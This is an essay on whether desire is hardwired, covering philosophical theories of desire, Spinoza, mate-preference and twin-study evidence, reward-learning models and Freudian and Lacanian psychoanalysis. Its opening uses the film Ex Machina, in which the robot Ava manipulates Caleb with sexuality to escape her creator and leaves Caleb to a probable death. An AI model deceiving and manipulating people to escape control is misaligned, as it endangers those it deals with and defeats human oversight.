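# Is Desire Hardwired? Excess, Contingency and Opacity in Human and Artificial Wanting

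## What "hardwired desire" could mean

Desire is the state of wanting something, such as a drink of water or revenge. Philosophers, biologists and psychoanalysts disagree about how far anyone can explain it. Some trace what people want to genes, the brain's reward circuits or a computation in the brain. Others argue that human desire goes beyond any need, that it depends on the accidents of a person's life, and that people often cannot tell what they want or why. Much of the disagreement depends on the word "hardwired", which covers several claims that could be true or false separately. The same questions now arise about machines, because engineers build programs that pursue goals.

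A scene in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015) illustrates much of the dispute. Nathan, an inventor, has brought Caleb, a young programmer, to his estate to judge whether his robot Ava is conscious. Ava flirts with Caleb, and Caleb asks whether Nathan programmed her to do it. Nathan replies, "I programmed her to be heterosexual, just like you were programmed to be heterosexual" (as quoted on IMDb). Caleb objects that nobody programmed him. Nathan insists that he was programmed, "by nature or nurture or both". He says Caleb didn't choose his type of woman by analysis, but acquired it from outside impressions that built up over time, probably without his noticing. Nathan denies that he programmed Ava's interest in Caleb specifically. He says she has a crush on Caleb, who is the first man she has met apart from her maker.

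In an essay on the film, Wes Alwan reads Nathan as separating the general shape of a desire from its particular object. Programming explains why Ava desires at all and why she desires men, but not why she picks Caleb. Alwan adds that no machine would seem convincingly human if a script fixed each of its loves in advance. Nathan is unreliable, however. He later calls Ava "a rat in the maze" with one way out (quoted in Musap, 2018, *Why Is “It” Gendered*), and tells Caleb that she needed manipulation and sexuality to take it. Ava does get out, leaving Caleb to a probable death, and on Alwan's reading she wanted escape all along. The comparison with people still holds despite Nathan's dishonesty, because a designer, or evolution, might settle what kind of thing a creature wants and leave the particular object to depend on what the creature happens to meet.

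*Fifty psychological and psychiatric terms to avoid* (Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues, 2015) lists "hard-wired" among the inaccurate or misleading terms. Lilienfeld and colleagues take it to mean inflexible in behaviour. They argue that experience can modify nearly all human capacities, including emotions and language, so very few are hardwired, except perhaps inborn reflexes. By that standard, almost no human desire is hardwired. People who call a desire hardwired often make a weaker claim, that genes and early development, or a designer's code, fix something about what a creature wants before experience or training shapes it. Thirst is hardwired in this weaker sense, even though people can put off drinking.

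### Three theories of what a desire is

Suppose Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't, she will still feel the urge to. The thought of tea will please her, the lack of it will bother her, and her mind will keep going back to it. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). The philosophical problem is to say which of these effects makes Nora's state a desire and which merely accompany it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorted the main naturalistic answers by whether they treat action, pleasure or learning as essential.

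The action theory of desire has the most adherents. On this view, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her tea. She may not act on that disposition, because she is asleep or wants something else more. Without the reference to belief, any tic would count as a desire, and a woman with a tendency to stutter would therefore want to stutter. Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample that applies even with this reference. A tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and his nerves then make him serve that way. He has the disposition but doesn't want to double-fault. Some action theorists reply that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, and that the player's belief about his serve has no such function. The theory may also be too narrow, since it seems to exclude wants that no action could serve, such as the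 wish never to have been born. Action theorists can call these mere wishes rather than desires.

Pleasure theorists define desire in terms of feeling. On their view, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to be pleased when it seems to her that she has tea and displeased when it seems that she doesn't. Galen Strawson defended this view by imagining creatures that could feel but had no capacity to act. It seems natural to say that they want the things that would please them. Critics reply that the theory mistakes an effect of desire for desire itself, since pleasure normally comes from getting what one already wanted.

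According to Schroeder's own learning theory, Nora wants tea if her brain uses its representation of having tea to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process that strengthens whatever led to a reward. Her trips to the kettle and her enjoyment are then ordinary effects of the desire, not part of what it is. The theory oddly implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want sunny days, provided it could represent them and learn in the right way. Several critics don't accept this implication, but Schroeder does, because he treats desire as a natural kind whose nature science has to discover.

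None of these theories settles where Nora's taste for tea came from, but they have different implications for how well she could know about it. If desire is a disposition to feel, her feelings give her evidence of it. If it is a disposition to act, she can misjudge it, as people misjudge how they would behave in a fire. If it is a learning process in her brain, she may notice only its effects.

### Four claims in one word

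Calling a desire hardwired may be a claim about its *origin*, that genes or code fix what the creature wants. It may also be a claim about *constitution*, that the desire is nothing more than a state of the brain or a computation, or about *prediction*, that anyone who knew those states well enough could predict the desire. People often assume a fourth claim along with these, about *self-knowledge*, that the one who desires can tell what its own desires are, perhaps because a fixed programme sounds like a list that its owner could consult. People tend to accept or reject all four claims together, but some can easily be true without the others.

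If "hardwired" describes a desire's origin, it means inborn. Ben, another character from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, a hockey team, to win, and he wants it for its own sake. He wasn't born with this desire, though it may be a state of his brain, a neuroscientist with enough access might predict it, and Ben knows he has it. A psychological hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake and that this one desire is innate, would say that Ben wants the victories as a means to pleasure. His desire would then have an inborn root, but the desire for the Blue Jackets to win would still not be inborn.

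Constitution can also fail on its own. Suppose that desires belong to a separate soul, and that each brain state brings with it, by a fixed law, a state of that soul. Desires would then be something beyond the brain. But genes could still fix what the soul wants, because they build the brain. An observer of the brain could still predict those desires, because the laws are reliable, and the soul could still see its own desires clearly. Few philosophers of mind would now defend this form of dualism, but it is coherent, and it shows that successfully predicting someone's desires from a brain scan would not by itself prove that the desires *are* brain states.

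The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential account of why prediction fails. He held that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict deterministic laws allow anyone to predict and explain mental events. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he wanted to keep materialism and avoid reductionism. Most earlier philosophers who identified mind with brain had expected science to find laws linking types of mental state to types of brain state, and had based the identity on those laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that Davidson instead argued for the identity from the absence of such laws. A follower of Davidson can grant that a baby's wish for milk is inborn and that thirsty adults know they are thirsty. Rough forecasts, such as Nora's boyfriend's bet on the tea, are also still possible,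 since Davidson denied only strict laws.

Finally, a desire can be hardwired without the person who has it knowing why they have it. A newborn's desire for milk is inborn, and any parent can predict it. It may well be nothing more than a state of the nervous system, but the newborn has no idea why it wants milk. Adults sometimes understand their own desires little better. A reviewer for the British Film Institute notes that Nathan checked Caleb's pornography profile to make sure that Ava would be his type. Nathan could therefore foresee Caleb's attraction to her, and he knew one of its causes that Caleb did not.

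### Excess, contingency and opacity

Opponents of hardwiring rely mainly on three features of desire, and these do not all threaten the same claims.

*Excess* is wanting that goes beyond what need, survival or the person's own good would call for. A man who ruins himself over a feud with a neighbour shows it, and so perhaps does a collector with nine thousand stamps who cannot sleep for want of one more. Some philosophers define desire by a cluster of typical features, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may include that creatures tend to want what is good and what they need to survive and reproduce. Excess is at odds with these tendencies, but a few ruinous feuds do not refute them, because tendencies allow exceptions. Excess mainly challenges the claim that desire is hardwired in origin. The argument is that natural selection preserved genes for useful wants, so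 genes did not fix a want that is useless or worse. Its weak point is the assumption that selection leaves only useful wants. Some writers also use excess to challenge the claim that desire is hardwired in constitution, on the ground that a mechanism for meeting needs could never produce wants that go beyond them, but that step needs a separate argument.

*Contingency* is dependence on events that could easily have gone otherwise. If Ben had grown up in another city, he might well have loved another team or not cared about hockey at all. This counts directly against the claim of origin, at least for the particular things people want. How much it counts against the claim of prediction depends on what the forecaster knows. Nobody could have predicted from Ben's genome at birth that he would love the Blue Jackets, though somebody might be able to tell from his brain today. Contingency doesn't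 count against the claim of constitution, since brain states have accidental histories too. A contingent desire can still have causes. A chance meeting on a train is itself caused, and it can change whom a person loves for decades.

*Opacity* is a subject's inability to know what it wants, or why, by looking inward. Caleb knows that he wants Ava but not why. A deeper ignorance is not knowing what one wants, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone whose desire for a new inkstand makes them clumsily smash the old one, though the desire hasn't affected their thoughts or feelings. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan went further and treated opacity as part of what human desire is. Opacity is the only one of the four claims that threatens self-knowledge.

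Opacity also affects the argument over origin. Caleb's protest that nobody programmed him rests on introspection. If people cannot see the causes of their desires, such reports are very weak evidence, since a programmed man and an unprogrammed one would make the same protest. Opponents of hardwiring are usually the ones who emphasize opacity, but here it weakens evidence for their own side.

### Spinoza on desire and its hidden causes

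The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) saw this three centuries before the film. He thought that everything in nature, including human desire, follows necessarily from its causes, and he wrote in the preface to Part III of the *Ethics* that he would treat human actions and desires as though they were lines, planes and solids. In the appendix to Part I, he starts from two facts that he expected everyone to grant, that people are born ignorant of the causes of things and that they seek what is useful to them and are conscious of doing so. He concluded that people think themselves free because they are aware of their desires but don't think about the causes of those desires.

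In Part III of the *Ethics*, Spinoza writes that an infant believes it freely wants milk, an angry child that it freely wants revenge, and a drunk that he freely says what he will later wish he hadn't. In a letter, Spinoza imagines a thrown stone that begins to think in mid-flight. Aware only of its own effort to keep moving, the stone would believe that it kept going purely because it wished to. The example shows that people would feel free even if their desires had determining causes, so the feeling cannot be evidence against such causes, though the example does not prove that they exist.

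Spinoza was a determinist, but his position on the four claims is unusual. In Part III he holds that a decision of the mind and an appetite of the body are the same thing, conceived either as thought or as physical extension. He does not reduce the decision to a brain process, because he also denies that the body can make the mind think. Prediction is possible in principle for someone who knows all the causes, though he conceded that nobody yet understood the body well enough to explain everything it does. He defined desire as "appetite with consciousness thereof", so people do know their desires, but they don't know where those desires came from. He qualified this elsewhere in Part III, remarking that people pulled about by conflicting emotions do not know what they wish.

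Spinoza gave accident a large role in the origin of desires. He held that every being strives to persist in its existence and that this striving is its essence, but he argued that anything can become a cause of desire by accident. If someone once felt two emotions together, one that left his powers unchanged and one that raised or lowered them, whatever later revives the first will also revive the second. In this way people come to love or hate things without knowing why. Nathan's theory of Caleb's taste in women is much the same. Strictly, nothing in Spinoza's universe could have gone otherwise, but a desire formed this way depends on which experiences happened to coincide in that person's life, and neither the person's nature nor the object's required it.

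Spinoza also rejected a theory often credited to Socrates, that to want something is to think it good. He held that people judge things good because they want them, rather than the other way round. If he is right, the reasons people give for a desire may be products of that desire, so asking for reasons is a poor way to find its causes.

Excess is the one feature that Spinoza's system has little room for. He held that the essence of each thing is its striving to persist and that nothing contains what could destroy it, so a wish for one's own ruin has to come from an outside cause. He could explain a drunk's regrets, or a man who sees the better course and takes the worse. But at the end of Part II of the *Ethics*, while answering an old puzzle about a donkey that starves between equal meals, he admitted that he did not know what to make of a man who hangs himself.

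## The case for hardwiring: genes and reward

Spinoza took it as basic that every being strives to persist. Since Darwin, biologists have been able to explain where that striving comes from. Animals that didn't want food, safety or mates left few descendants, so the animals alive today mostly inherited those wants. The best case for hardwiring is that natural selection explains why people everywhere want some of the same things, and a learning system in the brain explains how those few wants give rise to the rest, such as the desire to collect stamps, without a separate gene for each.

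### Wants that people share

Suppose a gene makes its carriers want something a little more, and getting that thing leads to more surviving children. The gene will spread, and after enough generations nearly everyone will share that desire. Hardly anyone disputes this argument for water or warmth, but it becomes contested when psychologists use it to predict subtler desires, especially what people look for in a mate.

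The American psychologist David Buss reasoned that having a child requires much more time and energy from a woman than from a man. He expected both sexes to want a kind, intelligent and healthy partner, but predicted that women would care more about a partner's resources and men more about youth and good looks, as signs of fertility. He tested these predictions in *Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989), with 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Women rated good financial prospects as more important than men did in 36 of the 37 samples, and men rated good looks as more important than women did in 34. Both sexes rated kindness and intelligence highest.

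For the next thirty years, most research on the question reanalysed Buss's data. Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, reported data from a new sample of 14,399 people. Participants rated their ideal long-term partner on five traits, from 1 (for example, "very unkind") to 7 ("very kind"). On average, women wanted better financial prospects than men did (5.48 against 5.11), and men wanted more physical attractiveness than women did (5.85 against 5.56). Both sexes set higher ideals for kindness, intelligence and health than for either of these traits.

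These differences are real but small. The gap on financial prospects is about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings followed two bell curves that far apart, a randomly chosen woman would ask for more than a randomly chosen man about 58 times in 100. Walter and colleagues used all five ratings together to guess each person's sex and were right 63 percent of the time. Since about 55 percent of the participants were women, guessing "woman" every time would have been right nearly as often.

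Even a universal difference might not be inborn. The psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood proposed in 1999 that mate preferences come from social roles. They argued that men's greater upper-body strength and women's childbearing lead societies to divide work between the sexes, and that people then develop preferences that suit their roles. A woman with few ways to earn money has good reason to want a husband who can earn it. This theory also predicts much the same pattern in every country, as long as all of them still divide work by sex. But it implies that the differences should shrink as men and women become more equal.

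That prediction has done badly on stated preferences. Walter and colleagues tried six measures of gender equality. Only one was associated with a smaller sex difference in preferences for financial prospects, and none with a smaller difference in preferences for looks. In *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019) also found little evidence of the link among 3,073 people in 36 countries. The role theory did better at predicting people's actual partners. Women's partners were on average 2.4 years older, men's were 2.3 years younger, and both gaps were narrower in more equal countries. However, a partner's age depends on who is available and willing as well as on what a person wants.

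Some evolutionary psychologists had predicted that people would care more about looks, health and intelligence where infectious disease is common, but Walter and colleagues found no such effect once they allowed for wealth, region, latitude and religion. Neither theory explains why the gap on financial prospects was almost five times as large in China as in Spain. The evolutionary account had considerable success in predicting the direction of the average differences, but it is little help in predicting how much a particular woman in Madrid will care about money.

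### How much of the difference between people is genetic

Buss's argument concerns wants that nearly everyone has. Other researchers study how far genes account for the differences between people, mainly by comparing twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some trait than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

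The calculation goes as follows. Let *A* be the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and *C* the share that comes from the home the twins grew up in. Identical twins have both in common, so the correlation between them, *r*MZ, is *A* + *C*. (MZ stands for monozygotic, from one egg, and DZ for dizygotic, from two.) Fraternal twins have the home in common but only half the genetic part, so *r*DZ is ½*A* + *C*. Subtracting one from the other removes the home and leaves ½*A*. Doubling the result gives the heritability:

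*A* = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ)

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled nearly every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 2 × (0.64 − 0.34) = 0.60. The shared home accounts for 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04 of the variation, and the remaining 0.36 comes from whatever makes twins from the same home differ.

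People usually quote a lower figure from this work, 49 percent, which is lower because it averages the heritabilities that the original studies reported. Researchers can't use twin correlations alone to estimate the effects of a shared home and of particular combinations of genes at the same time, so they choose which to include based on the correlations in their own sample. Polderman and colleagues showed that choosing this way can lower the reported heritabilities by about a tenth, roughly enough to account for the difference.

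*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists the assumptions behind both figures. The main one is that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this affects the trait, the formula counts the effect as genetic. Another is that people don't choose partners who resemble them. When they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formula underestimates the genetic share. The leftover part combines experiences that only one twin had, random events in development and measurement errors.

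Heritability describes how much genes account for differences within a population, so it can be close to zero for a trait that genes build in everyone. If all people wanted water equally when dehydrated, the desire would still be inborn, but it would have no heritability because there would be no differences to explain. A heritability of 49 percent also doesn't mean that genes produced half of anyone's desire.

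Few of the traits in the pool were desires. Most concerned psychiatric conditions, metabolism or cognition. But researchers have found genetic influence on traits closer to wanting. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* describes a 1976 study of the interests and personalities of 850 twin pairs. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, by a surprisingly similar amount across traits. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sexual Orientation* reports that twin studies have put the heritability of sexual orientation at between 30 and 50 percent. However, Polderman and colleagues found some of the lowest heritabilities among what they called social values, where the shared home accounted for 27 percent of the variation. The home also had a substantial effect on religion, so genes seem to matter less for wants that children take from their families.

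Twin studies don't identify specific genes, so geneticists use genome-wide association studies, which test common single-letter differences in DNA, one by one, for a link with a trait. The largest such study of sexual behaviour, *Large-scale GWAS reveals insights into the genetic architecture of same-sex sexual behavior* (Ganna, Verweij and colleagues, 2019), used data from 477,522 people in Britain and the United States to compare those who had ever had a same-sex partner with those who never had. It found a reliable link at five places in the genome. These links are weak. For example, Harvard Magazine's *There's (Still) No Gay Gene* reports that 3.6 percent of men with a T at one spot on chromosome 11 had had sex with a man, compared with 4 percent of men with a G there.

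Together, the variants the team tested accounted for between 8 and 25 percent of the differences between people. The five reliable ones accounted for much less than 1 percent, and the Broad Institute's *Perspectives on the complex genetics of same-sex sexual behavior* concludes that nobody can meaningfully predict a person's same-sex behaviour from their genes. These findings are compatible because statisticians can estimate the total influence of thousands of variants without knowing what each one does, but they would need to know each tiny effect accurately to predict one person's behaviour. The number of sexual partners a person has had shows the same pattern. According to *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity*, common variants account for about 13 percent of the differences, but a score built from them predicts only 0.8 percent of them.

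The study also measured sexual behaviour, which depends on opportunity as well as motive, as Diamond points out in *Mining the Gaps*. Ganna and colleagues themselves said that their measure could not stand in for sexual orientation. According to the Broad Institute's *For all this science, what did we learn?*, a critical essay on the study, reports of same-sex behaviour in the data rose three- to sixfold over thirty years. Genes cannot have changed that quickly, and the essay attributes the rise to reduced stigma. Some of the variants might therefore affect how willing people are to act on a desire, or to tell a researcher about it, rather than the desire itself.

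So the genetic evidence supports a moderate claim about origin, that genes affect which desires people have and how strong they are. It gives almost no support to the claim that a person's desires can be predicted from their genome. It also can't explain a passion for stamps on its own, since a genome cannot list every object someone might come to love. Defenders of hardwiring turn to reward to explain such specific desires.

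### Desire as reward

Schroeder's learning theory is the best-developed attempt to identify desire with a mechanism. He set it out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They define wanting something for its own sake as "to constitute [it] as a reward" (quoted in Pober, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, 2024). A reward in this sense is anything that triggers a particular kind of learning, whether or not it is pleasant or earned.

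Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner moves towards him, he steps back in time, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a learning signal, he becomes more likely to step back the next time she approaches. Her smile, or the approval it shows, was a reward, so he wanted it. Juan need not notice that he is learning. He still wants her approval when he is asleep, because the desire is a lasting arrangement in his brain. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb that stays connected to its switch when it is off.

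Arpaly and Schroeder reached this view by treating desire much as chemists treated water. People recognized water by its look and taste long before anyone knew it was H₂O, and they recognize desire by its effects on action, feeling and thought. If one thing in the brain normally produces all these effects, that thing is desire. Schroeder argued that it is the reward system, a circuit in the midbrain and basal ganglia that uses the chemical dopamine.

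The reward theory has some attractive results. A father may do less for his daughter when he is exhausted, and feel less at the thought of her, but it would be odd to say that he wants her to be well any less. On the reward theory, his desire keeps its strength and only its effects weaken. The theory also handles a case devised by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man switches on every radio he comes across, without enjoying it and without any reason. He is disposed to do it but doesn't seem to want to. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, because a mere disposition to act isn't a reward. Pober notes a possible difficulty. If switching on a radio did set off the man's learning signal, but still brought him no pleasure and served no purpose he could name, the theory would imply that he wants the radios on, and some people will still find that odd.

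### How a neutral thing acquires value

The learning signal is central to the case for hardwiring, because it explains how a brain that begins with a few rewards can end up pursuing thousands of things. Computer scientists describe it with an equation:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the learner's present situation, *s*′ is the next one, and *r* is the reward that arrives during the step between them. *V* is the reward the learner expects from a situation onwards. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error δ is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to its estimate *V*(*s*).

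Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and is always followed by a sip of juice worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learner corrects its estimates by half of each error. The light's value starts at zero. Because nothing predicts the light, the expected reward just before it comes on can stay at zero. On the first trial, the light produces no error, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that error is added to the light's value, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the juice produces an error of only 0.5 because the learner now half expects it.

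| Trial | Light's value before | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.788 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| After many | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The juice is the same throughout, but the learning signal moves from the juice to the light. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of the light drops to 0.5.

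Neuroscientists have recorded this shift in animals. Pober describes a 1992 experiment in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first the monkeys pressed both levers somewhat erratically, and activity in their dopamine system rose when the juice came. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the activity rose when the light blinked instead. Some neuroscientists doubt that the dopamine system computes reward at all, but Pober knows of no challenge to the idea that brains predict rewards and learn from errors in those predictions.

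Value can also spread from one cue to another. Suppose that, once the light is worth 1, a tone starts to sound before it. No juice arrives between the tone and the light, so *r* is zero, but the light still produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The tone is worth 0.45 after one trial, and its value approaches 0.9 over many trials. The learner now values the tone because of the light, which it valued only because of the juice.

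Defenders of hardwiring can explain stamps in the same way. Imagine a boy whose father praises him whenever he finds a new stamp. The praise is a reward, perhaps because he was born to like it, or perhaps because he learned to like it when it came with food and hugs. The stamps gain value from the praise, and the shop that sells them gains value from the stamps. A mathematician's love of proofs might begin with a teacher's approval. No gene specifies stamps or proofs, and a different father or teacher would have led to different wants. Ben's love of the Blue Jackets could have a similar history. Defenders of hardwiring accept much of what their opponents say about contingency, and add a mechanism to the chance associations that Spinoza described.

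This explanation has a gap, however. Once the father stops praising him, each new stamp should bring a negative error, as the light did without the juice, and the boy's interest should fade. Yet many collectors carry on for decades after the praise has ended. Other rewards may take over, such as the admiration of fellow collectors. Schroeder replies that learning can also make us desire new things for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a baby who wants a dry bottom and a full stomach. Its mother's presence often comes just before both, and the baby comes to want it for its own sake, whether or not it notices that she is useful. But the equation changes only *V*, the expected reward, and takes *r* as given. For the boy to want stamps for their own sake, stamps must become a source of *r*. The theory therefore needs a further process that turns predictors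 of reward into rewards, and the trials with the light and the juice don't show one.

### Objections to the reward theory

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's 2004 book shifts between two meanings of "reward". Schroeder argues that the science of learning can discover what reward is, and that a reward is something given to a person who desires it, so the same science can discover what desire is. But scientists use the word for whatever strengthens behaviour, while in ordinary speech a reward is something that a person deserves or works for. If the argument switches between these meanings, its conclusion doesn't follow. Arpaly and Schroeder can drop this argument and rely on the comparison with water, which requires only that action, feeling and thought have a single common cause.

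Whether the brain contains such a cause is a scientific question, and the reviewer thinks Schroeder answered it too soon. Dopamine cells respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as to reward, and about 14 percent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain. Defenders of Schroeder's view might count novelty as a reward, but the response to pain is harder for them to explain, because Arpaly and Schroeder assign aversions to a separate punishment system.

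The reviewer also objects to Schroeder's account of hunger. Schroeder counted only stable desires as wants for a thing's own sake, and the desire for food comes and goes with appetite. He concluded that a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll wants it as a means of keeping blood sugar and other bodily levels steady. The reviewer finds this implausible, since the child wants the roll itself. Keeping those levels steady is the biological function of hunger, not the child's goal. The reviewer seems right, but the theory can accommodate this correction. Its defenders could say that eating is itself a reward whose size depends on the state of the body.

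Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. On their theory, a person wants whatever the system registers as rewarding when it arrives. In one of Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but tries them at a dinner party out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer buys a Milky Way, a chocolate bar he adored as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could make this more plausible by saying that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Both would then be mistaken about what they want. Pober finds it more natural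 to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge formed a new desire at dinner.

Pober's main argument concerns timing. A desire has to move people to act before they have what they want, but the brain cannot register a reward as received until it arrives. A prediction comes early enough, so Pober identifies wanting something with the reward system's expectation that it will be rewarding. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this idea because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that tomorrow will be sunny in Boston. If the day turns out grey, the believer should drop the belief, whereas someone with the desire should change the weather if they can. The two differ in how a person should use them, so a prediction can still serve as a desire.

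The choice between the original theory and Pober's version affects how much we should blame addicts. Addicts' reward systems predict far more reward from a drug than it delivers. On the original theory, some of the pull towards the drug is therefore not part of the addict's desire, and Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addicts deserve less blame for giving in to it. On Pober's version, the exaggerated prediction is itself the desire, so this excuse fails, though he thinks addicts may have others.

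The philosopher of mind Peter Carruthers rejects both versions. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he holds that to want something is to represent it with pleasure built in. When a woman considers a swim, her brain responds to the imagined swim with some degree of pleasure, which makes the swim attractive. Schroeder treated pleasure as an effect of the reward system, partly because rats deprived of that system still seem to enjoy tastes. This is evidence against equating pleasure with dopamine, but Carruthers can accept it if pleasure has another basis in the brain. He also holds that pleasure carries information about what is good for an animal's survival and reproduction, and that desires, like beliefs, can therefore be mistaken. If he is right, Schroeder has picked the wrong mechanism, but desire is still a brain state shaped by natural selection.

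## Desire as lack: Freud, Kojève and Lacan

Schroeder, Pober and Carruthers disagree about which brain state a desire is, but each of them ties desire to things that can reward or please a person. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan (1901–1981) thought that human desire begins instead with a lack that no object can fill, and that children acquire it as they learn to speak. He built this theory largely from Sigmund Freud's account of the drives and the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's 1930s lectures on Hegel.

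### Instinct and drive

Freud (1856–1939), the Viennese founder of psychoanalysis, called the pressures that move people *Triebe*, or drives. The standard English translation calls them instincts, as in the title of his main paper on the subject, *Instincts and their Vicissitudes* (1915). This obscures the fact that a drive, unlike an instinct, has no fixed object. An instinct is an inherited pattern of behaviour, such as a newly hatched sea turtle's crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which is usually the sea.

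According to Freud, a drive has a source, some process in the body, and a pressure, the amount of work it demands of the mind. Its aim is always satisfaction, which comes from removing the excitation at the source. Its object is whatever the person uses to get that satisfaction. Freud thought the object was the most variable part because it is not tied to the drive from the start. Encyclopedia.com's *Instincts and Their Vicissitudes* adds that people can avoid an outside stimulus but cannot escape the continuing pressure of a drive. For example, someone dazzled by a lamp can turn away from it, but has no similar way to escape hunger.

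In *Three Essays on the Theory of Sexuality* (1905), Freud used thumb-sucking to show how a drive can separate from a need. A baby first sucks because it is hungry, and finds that sucking is pleasant. Later it sucks its thumb, which gives no milk. Freud thought adult sexual desire develops in a similar way, so accidents of childhood can attach it to almost anything, including objects such as shoes.

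Freud's theory therefore partly supports the claim that desire is hardwired in origin. The pressure is inborn and comes from the body, while the objects of desire come from the person's life. Nathan made much the same distinction between what he programmed into Ava and her crush on Caleb.

### Repeating what hurts

For most of his career, Freud believed that the mind works to keep its level of excitation low, and that people feel a fall in excitation as pleasure and a rise as unpleasure. He called this the pleasure principle. It allows for delay, as when a hungry person works all morning to earn lunch. But in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920) he collected cases that did not seem to fit. Soldiers back from the First World War dreamed repeatedly of the events that had traumatised them, although Freud had held that dreams fulfil wishes. Some patients re-enacted with him the rejections of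 their childhood, which could never have been pleasant. He also described people who kept meeting the same misfortune, such as a benefactor whose protégés all eventually left him in anger.

Another case was a game that Freud's eighteen-month-old grandson invented. The boy's mother sometimes left him for hours. Brahnam's *Primordia of Après-Coup, Fractal Memory, and Hidden Letters* describes how he would throw a cotton reel out of sight with a cry that Freud heard as *fort* ("gone"), then pull it back with a welcoming *da* ("there"). The return was understandably enjoyable, but he often played only the first half. Freud suggested that the boy was taking control of something he had previously endured, or taking revenge by throwing his mother away. Both explanations are compatible with the pleasure principle, so Freud did not rest his argument on the game.

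Freud concluded from the other cases that people have a compulsion to repeat that is more basic than the search for pleasure. He then proposed, while admitting he was speculating, that every living thing has a drive to return to a lifeless state. This death drive locates the wish for ruin within the person, whereas Spinoza had traced it to outside causes.

The evidence for this is weak. Nobody chooses a nightmare, and a terrifying memory may return without anyone wanting it to. Freud himself suggested that the soldiers' dreams were late attempts to master the shock. The benefactor is a better example because he chose his protégés, but he may simply have been a poor judge of character or hard to live with. The cases show that people pursue pleasure less reliably than Freud had assumed, but not that they want the pain.

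### Wanting what others want

Kojève (1902–1968) was born in Russia and taught in Paris. Lacan attended his seminar on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève*, influenced many leading French intellectuals. In *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1947), which the writer Raymond Queneau edited from the lectures, Kojève begins with a man who is absorbed in looking at something and forgets himself until hunger makes him say "I". To satisfy his hunger, the man has to destroy or transform the food.

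Kojève thought that hunger gives a man only the sense of himself that an animal has. He assumed that a self takes on the nature of what it wants, and food is just a thing. To become conscious of himself as a person, the man must therefore want something that is not a thing. Kojève believed that only another desire qualifies, because an unsatisfied desire is a kind of emptiness, the presence of something absent. He compared human beings to the hole in a gold ring, which could not exist without the gold but is as essential to the ring as the gold is.

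For Kojève, human desire is desire for another's desire. A lover wants the other person's body, but he also wants her to want him. Kojève took this to mean that he wants recognition, which is to be valued for what he is. He added that people can want an object because others want it. Soldiers have risked their lives for a medal or an enemy's flag, though both are biologically useless.

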